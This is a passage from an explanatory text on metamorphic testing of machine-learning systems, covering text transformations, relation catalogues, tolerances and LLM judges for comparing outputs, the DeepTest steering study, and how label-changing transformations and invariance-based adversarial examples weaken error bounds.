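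Some changes are so large that they are hard to dismiss. Autumn's steering angle moved by more than 40 degrees on 10,239 of the snowy images. But the researchers judged the realism of their images by eye, so their objection to DeepTest also applies to DeepRoad, though less strongly. A model's output may change because of flaws in the generated images that no real camera would produce.

### Changing text

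Text transformations range from single characters to whole passages. The table applies some of them to the sentence "The plot is good."

| Change | Follow-up | Expected sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two characters | The polt is good. | Same |
| Replace a noun with a synonym | The story is good. | Same |
| Add an emphasising adverb | The plot is really good. | More positive |
| Replace the full stop with an exclamation mark | The plot is good! | More positive |
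| Add a negation | The plot is not good. | Different |

Testers also shuffle sentences, add irrelevant ones, switch between active and passive voice, or translate a text into another language and back. The expected output depends on both the edit and the task. Adding "not" to "The film was good" should change its sentiment, but a program that sorts texts by subject should still file it under film.

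Cho and colleagues implemented 36 relations, using ordinary code to make the follow-up inputs for 15 and a language model for the other 21. Ordinary code is enough for adding a random sentence or imitating keyboard mistakes. Paraphrasing is harder to write as a fixed rule, so they asked Hermes 2, an open language model, to return only a paraphrase of each text. A language model usually produces grammatical sentences, whereas a program that swaps words from a list may not, but the model may change the meaning. The researchers did only preliminary checks on how well Hermes 2 followed its instructions. Hermes 2 was also one of the three models they were testing, so it answered questions it had rewritten itself.

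### A catalogue of 191 relations

To find existing relations for language tasks, Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024. They reviewed 1,024 papers, kept 44 and extracted 191 relations for 24 tasks, including translation, summarization and toxicity detection. All 44 papers dated from 2018 or later, although metamorphic testing was already twenty years old in 2018. They excluded papers that tested only for bias or unfairness.

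The most common relation between outputs was equivalence, followed by difference. Cho and colleagues suggest that equivalence is common because it is the simplest relation. It is also convenient, since a tester can use typos, synonyms and paraphrases in almost any task without working out how the answer should change. However, a constant classifier satisfies every equivalence relation. A tester who picks relations at random from the catalogue may therefore end up with a set that detects oversensitive models well but is poor at catching models that ignore their input.

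The number of relations for a task is a poor measure of how thoroughly researchers have studied it. Sentiment analysis has the most, with 32, but 20 come from one paper. Translation has 24 from 14 papers. The catalogue also lists close variants separately because they may expose different faults. For example, it has separate entries for replacing words with synonyms, replacing only nouns, and replacing words only in the premise of an inference problem.

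In 184 of the 191 relations, a condition on the inputs alone implies a condition on the outputs alone, so a tester can construct the follow-up inputs before seeing any outputs. Many of the relations also work for tasks other than the one they were first proposed for, and Cho and colleagues reused some in this way in their experiments with the catalogue.

### Finding new relations

For the first decade of metamorphic testing, testers mostly found relations by thinking about the particular program they were testing. This depends heavily on the tester's skill and experience. Li and colleagues found 75 papers published by the end of 2023 on more systematic methods, and 57 of them had appeared since 2019.

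Some methods guide human judgement by helping a tester derive specific relations from a general pattern. One such pattern is that a stricter search query should not return more pages than a looser one. The earlier rule about adding a keyword is one case of it. Excluding a word also makes a query stricter, while adding an alternative with "OR" makes it looser, so the pattern gives a relation for each operator.

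Another method, METRIC, divides the possible inputs into scenarios and presents them to the tester in pairs. For each pair, the tester decides whether the outputs must be related and, if so, specifies how. Testers can also chain existing relations, for example by paraphrasing a review and then adding a typo. Chaining can save test runs, but the order may matter, and some relations cannot follow others.

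Other methods automate more of the work. In 2013, Kanewala and Bieman trained classifiers that use the structure of a numerical function's code to predict which relations from a fixed list would hold for the function. MeMo, a later tool, searches programmers' comments for phrases such as "same as" and turns them into relations that a computer can check.

Ayerdi and colleagues' tool GENMORPH constructs relations with an evolutionary search. It runs a program and deliberately damaged copies of it on many pairs of inputs. The search repeatedly modifies candidate relations, favouring those that the original program satisfies and the damaged copies violate. Further testing removes candidates that fail on new inputs. For a function that computes powers, the tool generated the relation that lowering the exponent by one should divide the result by the base. For 18 of 23 Java methods, it produced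 relations that caught more than 20% of the seeded bugs.

GENMORPH assumes that the original program behaves correctly. If the program has a bug, the search may find a relation that describes the bug, so a person still needs to check the results. This is a serious obstacle for trained models, which testers already know to be wrong on some inputs. A search over a sentiment classifier's outputs could find that reviews mentioning subtitles always score lower, and the model's bias would then become a rule for testing it. GENMORPH also handles only numbers, true-or-false values and ordered sequences such as lists and strings, and its built-in transformations do not preserve the meaning of a sentence.

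Language models can write relations from general knowledge of a task instead of from the behaviour of one program. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, a weak model by 2026 standards, to write relations for the parking module of a self-driving car. The quality of the relations varied with the system's complexity, the detail in the scenario description, and the number of relations requested. People had to check each relation and sometimes improve it through further conversation with the model. Li and colleagues think this approach is most promising for experts in other fields who write their own software. These experts may know nothing about metamorphic testing, but they can often recognize a false claim about their own subject.

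## How two outputs are compared

Once the system has processed both inputs, the tester checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. An invariance relation requires them to be the same. This is usually easy to check for class labels, but for numbers and free text the tester must decide how much difference to allow. A poor choice causes false alarms or missed errors even if the relation is true.

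### Exact matching for labels

When a system chooses from a fixed set of labels, a script can check whether two outputs are identical. Cho and colleagues call this syntactic equivalence. Two texts are semantically equivalent if they have the same meaning, even in different words. For natural language inference, which has only three possible answers, Cho and colleagues used exact matching, and the comparison caused none of the false alarms they found by hand.

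Language models write text even when the task is to pick a label. One reply may be "neutral" and the next "The answer is neutral." A script that compares the raw text will report a violation, so testers first have to extract the label from each reply. If extraction fails on some replies, the model looks inconsistent even though only its phrasing has changed.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scoring method can matter. They gave models the same questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the conventional scoring method ignored the written reply and took the option the model gave the highest probability. Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage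 points. When another language model checked the written replies against the correct answers, the standard deviation was only half a percentage point.

Accuracy can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 ARC-Challenge questions and found that 14% of them got a right answer under some instructions and a wrong one under others. Across all six benchmarks in the study, the figure was 27%. These gains and losses largely cancel out in an average, but a metamorphic test can detect them because it compares outputs pair by pair.

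Scripts can also work well if they recognize equivalent expressions. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that simplifies answers before comparing them, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can count as equal. The results were about as stable as those from the language model.

### Tolerances for numbers

Two numerical outputs may differ slightly even if both are acceptable. Testers therefore choose a tolerance τ and report a violation only if the outputs differ by more than τ.

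Suppose a steering angle counts as correct if it is within 5 degrees of the ideal. If one output is 4 degrees to the left of the ideal and the other is 4 degrees to the right, both are correct but they differ by 8 degrees, so a test that allows a difference of only 5 degrees would raise a false alarm. Allowing 10 degrees would prevent these false alarms, because two correct outputs cannot differ by more than that. But if one output is 2 degrees to the right of the ideal and the other is 11 degrees to the right, the second is wrong and they differ by only 9 degrees, so the wider tolerance would miss an error that the narrower one would catch. The tester cannot avoid both kinds of mistake without knowing the ideal angle.

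The choice of tolerance can change the violation rate by orders of magnitude. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates chess positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no possibility of castling should not change the rating. Among 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

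Sometimes testers know in advance about a harmless source of variation. When Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to forecast events, the probabilities were often multiples of 5%, so rounding alone could create a gap of up to 0.05. The researchers counted a violation as strong only if it exceeded 0.2. (For probabilities, testers can also measure how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the inconsistency.)

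Each forecasting question had four wordings, and the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts. Comparing each forecast only with the next could have missed larger differences across the set. With a tolerance of 15 percentage points, for example, 40% matches 50% and 50% matches 60%, but 40% does not match 60%.

### The DeepTest steering study

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, had to choose a tolerance for comparing the outputs of self-driving software. They tested three neural networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a public competition. Each network turned camera images into a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 stood for 25 degrees.

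The researchers distorted and blurred road images, changed their brightness and contrast, and added fog or rain. They also searched for combinations of changes that activated parts of the network that earlier images had not, hoping to find unusual behaviour.

The simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after the change. Tian and colleagues considered this too strict because a road image usually has no single correct angle, and a car can safely steer a little more or less sharply. They expected exact equality to cause many false alarms, so they based the tolerance on the network's usual error. For n original images, let θₒᵢ be the network's output for image i and θ̂ᵢ the human label. The mean squared error is:

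MSE_orig = (1/n) Σ(θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)²

If θₜᵢ is the output for the transformed image, the relaxed rule is:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ·MSE_orig

The tester chooses λ. A larger value allows bigger errors and so produces fewer reports.

The left side of this rule contains the label θ̂ᵢ where one would expect θₒᵢ, the output for the original image. Tian and colleagues therefore brought labels back when they relaxed the relation. Their rule compares a single output with a recorded answer, as an ordinary labelled test does. The tester doesn't have to label the transformed images but still needs a label for every original.

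This rule and a direct comparison of the outputs can give opposite results. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the rule allows a squared error of 0.3, or an error of about 0.55 on the network's scale, which is nearly 14 degrees. Suppose the label is straight ahead. If Chauffeur steers 12 degrees to the left on the original image and 12 degrees to the right in fog, the outputs are 24 degrees apart, but the rule reports no error. If it steers 15 degrees to the left both times, the outputs agree, but the rule reports an error.

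The rule also allows larger errors from less accurate networks. Epoch's mean squared error was 0.10, twice Rambo's, so the largest error Epoch could make without being reported was about 1.4 times Rambo's. DeepRoad later avoided both the labels and this extra allowance by setting a limit in degrees on the difference between the two outputs.

Some transformations needed more than a tolerance. If a tester rotates a road image by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle depends on what the rotated image shows, and may be far from the original label. Tian and colleagues therefore added a second filter. They counted errors for a simple transformation at a particular setting, such as rotation by 30 degrees, only if it met this condition:

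|MSE_trans − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

MSE_trans is the mean squared error between the model's outputs on the transformed images and the original labels. If a rotation changes the correct angle for many images, their original labels are wrong, so MSE_trans rises and the filter removes the rotation.

The number of errors that DeepTest reported for simple transformations depended heavily on both settings:

| λ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
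|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 |

For their main results, the researchers used λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. They did not apply the second filter to the combinations found by the search, or to fog and rain, because they reasoned that weather should not change the correct angle. They reported 6,339 errors in total, including 4,448 from fog, 741 from rain and 820 from the search. Rambo produced 4,112 of the fog errors.

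Tian and colleagues reviewed the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they acknowledged that this check was subjective. One would expect few false alarms with such a wide tolerance anyway, since few errors of 14 degrees are harmless. But Chauffeur could also steer 13 degrees off course without the test reporting an error.

The second filter can also hide real failures, and it is more likely to hide the more widespread ones. A transformation raises MSE_trans if it changes the correct answer or if the network handles it badly. If a network steers wrongly on nearly all dark images, its mean error on them will be high, and the filter will remove darkening from the test.

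One of the study's own experiments shows how this could have happened. Epoch's mean squared error was 0.10 on a set of original images and 0.18 on foggy versions. The difference of 0.08 is well above 0.03, so the filter would have removed fog from Epoch's test if the researchers had applied it. But when they retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images, its error on other foggy images fell to 0.10. This suggests that the foggy images still showed enough of the road to steer by, and that the original failure was Epoch's. (The training and test images came from the same recording, so Epoch may partly have learned that particular stretch of road.)

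### Similarity scores for text

For free text, testers often replace exact matching with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

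Cho and colleagues compared outputs using a small embedding model with two thresholds. Outputs counted as the same if they scored above 0.8, as different if they scored below 0.4, and as neither if they scored in between. The researchers had started with a single threshold of 0.6, borrowed from an earlier study that compared outputs by another method. They then examined trial results by hand and chose thresholds that kept 75% of the genuine violations in the trial data, accepting the loss of the rest to reduce false alarms.

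The right similarity threshold for one kind of answer may be wrong for another. Two long sentences can disagree about a date even though they share almost all of their words, and short answers with no words in common can mean the same thing. In question answering, for example, the similarity score often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

Better similarity scores would not help when a question has more than one acceptable answer. For example, when Cho and colleagues asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, "son" and "successor" were both correct. Terragni concludes that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle", so testers have to check it as they would any other oracle.

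### Language models as judges

Testers can also ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. This is usually easier than asking it whether one answer is correct, because the judge does not have to solve the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems by measuring how well each judge agreed with a reliable rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. DeepSeek v3, a large open model, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. Given the correct answer, a version of Qwen3 about 400 times smaller scored 0.97.

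Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found a similar gap with a much stronger judge. They had three judges grade 4,530 written answers to 755 questions about solar-cell research, for which they could compute the correct answers from a database. When they gave the judges the correct answer, they also gave them a tolerance, such as 1% for a single measurement or 5% for a median.

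| Judge | Given the correct answer? | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% |

Han and colleagues repeated some of the grading, and Claude gave the same verdict 99.7% of the time when it had the correct answer and 97.3% when it didn't. A judge can therefore give very consistent verdicts and still misjudge nearly a third of the correct answers.

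In a metamorphic test, the judge compares two outputs without a label showing whether either is correct. The task resembles comparing an answer with a reference, but both texts may be long or vague. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) reports evidence on a closer case, in which two Qwen2.5 models scored the consistency of five responses from the model under test by grouping them by meaning. On 100 such lists, the judges' scores exactly matched those of two human experts 66% of the time and were within one point 91% of the time. That may be good enough to estimate average consistency, but less so to decide whether a particular group of responses is a violation.

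If violations are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of a judge's reports wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs disagree, and that Claude makes mistakes at the same rates as when it had the correct answers in the solar-cell study. It would find nearly all 50 but also report about 22 of the 950 pairs that agree, so roughly 30% of its reports would be mistaken. A judge with Qwen3-8B's error rates would find about 41 of the 50 and wrongly report 69 others, so most of its reports would be mistaken.

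Chandak and colleagues restricted their tests on natural-language questions to those with a single correct answer. They point out that on some tasks, matching two outputs can be harder than checking each one. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, two very different drawings can both be right, and it is easier to look for a loop in each than to match the drawings. They also did not test whether a model could fool the judge with a vague answer or by listing several possibilities.

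### Separating randomness from inconsistency

Because a language model's outputs vary from run to run, some pairs disagree even if the paraphrase has no effect. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 70% of the time and "entailment" 30% of the time, both for a source input and for its paraphrase. The probability that the two outputs disagree is:

(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42

To separate randomness in a model's outputs from the effect of the input's wording, testers can run the identical input several times and measure how often the outputs disagree. If paraphrases produce disagreements much more often than exact repeats do, the wording probably affects the output.

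Fluri and colleagues ran this control for their forecasting test. They had already reduced the effect of randomness by asking each question at least three times and taking the median forecast. In the control, they replaced the four wordings of each question with four copies of one wording and kept everything else the same. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 6% of the questions still produced a strong violation, compared with 30.8% for the paraphrases. Randomness therefore explained just under a fifth of the strong violations.

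The paraphrasing test had only 104 questions, so these percentages correspond to about 6 and 32 questions, and the true share due to randomness could easily be higher than a fifth. The published control results cover only GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 had strong violations on 12.5% of the paraphrased questions. If its control rate were also 6%, randomness would explain about half of them.

Cho and colleagues instead repeated the failed tests, running each of the 99,099 groups that had violated a relation nine more times with the same inputs. Of these groups, 28% violated the relation in all ten runs, and 62% did so in at least six. The researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern.

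Their results also mean that 72% of the rerun groups satisfied the relation at least once, and that 8% never violated it again after the first run. The researchers did not rerun the groups that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another run. A single run can therefore give a reasonable estimate of the overall violation rate, but a much less reliable list of the inputs that cause violations.

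Investigating only the violations that recur on every run would miss many genuine errors. Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand and found that only 21% of those reflecting genuine errors recurred in all ten runs. The figure was between 0% and 11% for false alarms caused by a faulty comparison of outputs, depending on the type of mistake, but 46% for false alarms caused by a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. If a paraphrase turns a question into a different question, a model that answers both correctly will violate the relation on every run.

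## What happens when the transformation changes the correct answer

If a transformation changes the correct answer, an invariance test will report a violation when a model gets both inputs right, because the two outputs differ. It will also pass a model that does not respond to the change and so gives the same output for both inputs.

### Four possible outcomes

| | Outputs agree | Outputs differ |
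|---|---|---|
| Correct answer unchanged | The test passes. The outputs are both right or both wrong. | The test reports a violation. At least one output is wrong. |
| Correct answer changed | The test passes. At least one output is wrong. | The test reports a violation. Both outputs may be right. |

A paraphrasing program might turn "I can't recommend this film enough" into "I can't recommend this film", which changes high praise into criticism. If a classifier answers "favourable" and then "unfavourable", it is right both times, and the test raises a false alarm by flagging the difference. A classifier that answers "favourable" both times passes the test even though it is wrong about the second sentence.

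Language models often overlook such changes. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a coding-interview practice site. They changed a pivotal word in each problem, such as "max" to "min", and made more such changes in later rounds. They then ran each model's code on the tests for the original problem, and 46% of the programs passed, which means they still solved the old problem. When the researchers also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, the figure fell to 34%, which suggests that the models partly relied on the name to recognize a familiar problem.

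The remaining 54% did not necessarily solve the new problem. Code that solves neither problem also fails the old tests, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems even before any edits.

### Changes that are too small, and inputs with no answer

A difference relation can mislead the tester when the transformation changes the input too little to change the correct answer. The tester expects a new answer, so a model that correctly keeps its original answer violates the relation, and a model that wrongly changes it passes. For example, one relation in the catalogue by Cho and colleagues replaces keywords with unrelated terms and expects a different output. If the program picks the wrong word and replaces "popcorn" with "lawnmower" in a film review, the review reads oddly but is still just as favourable.

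Some follow-up inputs have no correct answer. Cho and colleagues give the example of a misspelling that turns "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" A model could reasonably guess "Santiago" or ask what the word means. If it asks, an invariance test will report a violation.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of handwritten digits, defines an ideal labeller that assigns each image either to a normal class or to a "garbage class" of images that nobody can label. A classifier that must choose a digit from 0 to 9 has no right output for an image in the garbage class, so neither agreement nor disagreement on such an image is useful evidence.

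It can be hard to decide when an input has reached this point. Ismailov and Asanova also deleted more and more of each programming problem. When they left the function's name in place, about 85% of the programs still passed the original tests after the last deletions. The paper says 90% of the text was deleted in total, although removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times would remove only about 65%. They describe the deletions as mostly harmless noise but also criticize the models for being too robust to them. A programmer who recognized the problem from the function's name might well have written the same code.

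### How many errors the violations still prove

If the tester knows how often the transformation changes the correct answer, the lower bound on errors needs only a small correction. The label-change rate δ is the share of pairs in which a supposedly label-preserving transformation did change the answer. Let:

- a be the share of pairs in which the outputs differ although the correct answer is the same
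- m be the share in which the outputs agree although the correct answer changed
- c be the share in which both the outputs and the correct answer changed

The violation rate is then v = a + c, and the label-change rate is δ = m + c. Subtracting one from the other gives v − δ = a − m. Every pair counted in a or m contains at least one wrong output, so the error rates on source and follow-up inputs must add up to at least a + m. Since a and m cannot be negative, their sum is at least as large as the difference between them:

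e_s + e_f ≥ a + m ≥ |a − m| = |v − δ|

When δ is 0, this is the earlier bound, e_s + e_f ≥ v.

In the earlier example, a tester ran 1,000 pairs and found 180 violations. If the transformation changed the correct answer in 70 of those pairs, up to 70 of the violations could be false alarms. The test then proves at least 110 errors among the 2,000 outputs instead of at least 180, so the minimum mean error rate falls from 9% to 5.5%.

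A model that made no errors would show 70 violations on these pairs, one for each changed answer. A model with no violations would make at least 70 errors, because it would get at least one input wrong in each of those 70 pairs. A tester who ranked the two models by violation rate would therefore prefer the worse one.

The bound uses only the number of changed answers. A tester who also knows which pairs changed can count a and m directly. If 40 of the 70 changed pairs are among the violations, then 140 violations are real and the other 30 changed pairs passed despite containing an error, which proves 170 errors. The total could range from 110 to 250, depending on how many changed pairs are among the violations.

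Inputs with no correct answer weaken the bound further. If another 30 follow-ups are unanswerable, the tester has to exclude those pairs, and in the worst case all 30 were violations. That leaves 150 violations and 70 changed answers, so the tester can be sure of only 80 errors.

For a fixed set of pairs, the label-change rate δ does not depend on the model. As models improve, the violation rate v should fall towards δ, and false alarms will make up a growing share of the violations. A label-change rate of 5% matters little when a model violates the relation on 40% of pairs, but it could explain every violation when a model violates the relation on only 5% of pairs.

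The same bound works for difference relations if δ is replaced by the share of pairs in which the answer failed to change.

### The same change can be safe for one task and not for another

Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, but an image of a 0 or a cat keeps its label. Rotating a road image can also change the correct steering angle, so DeepTest had to filter out rotated images that might need a different one.

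Mirroring a photograph of a road doesn't change whether it contains a pedestrian, but it reverses the correct steering angle if the road is empty. If there is traffic, the reversed angle may be wrong, because mirroring also puts the car on the other side of the road.

Synonyms cause similar problems. Replacing "good" with "excellent" can change a review's star rating, but in question answering such swaps often leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, Cho and colleagues note that "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" have the same answer.

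In some tasks the correct answer depends on the exact wording of the input. SQuAD is a set of reading questions whose answers are phrases copied from a passage. If a tester rewords the answer phrase in the passage, the correct output changes even though the passage still means the same thing. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), a study of how rewording affects language models, therefore required every edit to a SQuAD passage to leave the answer phrase untouched.

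Transforming computer code can also change the correct answer, even though code has a precise meaning. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of bug-finding tools, which found that many publicly shared "semantics-preserving" transformations changed what the code did. Even a transformation that preserves a program's behaviour can change the correct answer to a question about the program. For example, adding a line that never runs doesn't affect the output, but it does change the correct answer if the task is to find unused code.

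### When people dispute the right answer

Suppose a tester changes a patient's sex in a medical query and expects the same advice. This is reasonable for a sprained wrist but wrong for a complication of pregnancy. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency triage by language models, excluded 22 cases from its comparisons because they involved pregnancy or sex-specific organs. Many other cases are less clear. The risk of heart disease differs between men and women, so doctors could reasonably disagree about whether a patient's sex should affect the advice for mild chest pain.

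One solution is to write cases in which sex should not matter. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used cases that clinicians had written for this purpose, based on standard medical texts and guidelines. Changing the patient's sex is then much less likely to change the correct answer, but the test no longer covers cases in which the role of sex is uncertain.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with physicians. The researchers changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. The models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

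Because a rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians made the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, accuracy still fell by 14.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.6 for GPT-4o. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this comparison favours them because it includes only cases in which most of them were consistent.

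The larger drops are hard to explain by changed answers alone. Still, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two versions are medically equivalent. A rewrite could make a case more worrying without changing most physicians' recommendations.

A tester who asks a language model to decide when sex is relevant may get inconsistent judgements, like those reported in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, judged the patient's gender relevant in 30.8% of cardiology cases with a male persona and 23.1% with a female one. For infectious diseases, when it had no assigned gender, it judged the patient's gender relevant in 40% of cases but necessary in 60%, which is contradictory because anything necessary must also be relevant. The groups of cases were probably very small (23.1%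 and 30.8% are 3 and 4 out of 13), so the exact percentages mean little. GPT-4.1 was generally more consistent but made the same kind of contradiction.

In other cases, people agree on the facts but disagree about values. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating groups identically, and that a model should sometimes recognize differences between them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) compares two questions about whether to raise the representation of particular social groups in a job. It holds that a model should treat all groups alike when the job is operating a sewing machine, where representation is fairly balanced, but may distinguish between them when the job is university teaching. Someone who opposes all efforts to raise particular groups' representation would expect the model to treat groups alike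 in both cases.

No single value of δ will then be acceptable to everyone, but the tester can calculate the bound for each view. If one group of reviewers thinks the correct answer changed in 20 of the 1,000 pairs and another thinks it changed in 90, the 180 violations imply at least 160 errors on the first view and at least 90 on the second. Both groups should accept that there are at least 90 errors, even if they disagree about which outputs are wrong.

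### Small changes to handwritten digits

Much of the research on changed answers comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. This research usually relies on an invariance relation: a sufficiently small change to an image should not change its class. Tramèr and colleagues studied what happens when this is false. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as a slightly altered image x* that has a new correct label but gets the same output as the original image x:

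f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, which classified x correctly, and ε is the largest change allowed. Such an image passes an ordinary invariance test even though the model's output for it is wrong.

The researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their program took an image and searched the training set for a similar-looking image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. It then altered the original to resemble that image. One version changed as few pixels as it could, about 26 out of 784 on average when it succeeded. Another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

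Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label different from the original.

| Alteration | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
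| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Some of the other images had no clear label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports an earlier version of the experiment. For the 100 images with few altered pixels, people agreed on a new label for 48, agreed on the original label for 34, and reached no consensus on 18.

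Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model whose developers had proved that it would return the original label for at least 87% of the test digits, however the images were altered, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The proof was correct, but it did not show that the original label would still be right after the change. On the 100 images made automatically within this limit, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% (60% in the paper's introduction, 63% in its results). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%, little better than guessing among ten digits.

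The bound gives a similar result for the automated images. People gave new labels to 37 of them. If the model had classified the originals correctly, its output changed for only about 4, so at least 33 of its outputs must have been wrong. This is close to the 37 errors implied by its 63% agreement with people.

Among the images that people had relabelled after a few pixels changed, an ordinary network with no special defences agreed with people on 80%, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed on between 27% and 58%. Training a model to ignore small changes had therefore made it worse at noticing the ones that mattered. A developer who trains a model to pass an unsafe invariance test could cause the same problem.

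A model can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary test data. MNIST digits are neat and centred, so crude clues can predict their labels. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, although it would presumably be a poor one for digits in general.

They illustrate this with an artificial two-class task. The true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½. In the data that developers collect, a second feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁. A classifier that uses only x₂ will score well and give the same output after any change of up to 0.99 to each feature. But changing x₁ by slightly more than ½ can reverse the true class, and the classifier's output will stay the same.

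The researchers searched for changes that would alter the label, and random noise of the same size would rarely do so. The percentages in the table are therefore not estimates of δ for ordinary tests. They are more relevant to testers who search for follow-up inputs that cause violations. Such a search may find model errors, but it may also find inputs whose correct answer has changed, especially if the model makes few errors.

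### Later results on digits and photographs

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off with the hand-altered digits. Their network's answers matched people's on 80% of them before it was trained to resist small changes and on 57.9% afterwards. They also trained networks on automatically altered digits, but found that the labels from the program that made the images were unreliable. When they trained an ordinary network on 500 images with these labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten people, it fell only to 95.0%.

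Small alterations to a photograph can also change which category people see in it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used neural networks to find such alterations to photographs of animals, then asked people to choose among nine categories. Alterations designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the alterations came from a network trained to resist small changes, the largest ones led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. People saw each image for 0.2 seconds, but the effect was much the same at 0.8 seconds.

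*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much changes to the correct answer distort a standard test. The test alters 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection to try to fool a model. The researchers' best model misclassified 2,629 of the altered photographs. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 examined these, and the team concluded that 727 (28%) no longer fitted their original labels.

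About 39% of the 727 images were "deceptive", meaning the model and most of the human raters chose the same new class. The transformation had apparently changed the correct answer for these images, and the test wrongly counted the model's answers as errors. The rest were "ambiguous", with no clearly recognizable object. Leaving out all 727 images raises the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full test, assuming they would correctly label every image the model got right. The estimate is rough because there were so few raters. If it is about right, a model as good as a person would still appear to fail on about a tenth of the images.

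### Why no simple measure of distance will do

A tester might hope to avoid changed answers by finding a better measure of how different two inputs are. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure d aligned with the true labels if any two inputs of the same class are closer together than any two inputs of different classes that share one of them. That is, if x and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has a different one, then:

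d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

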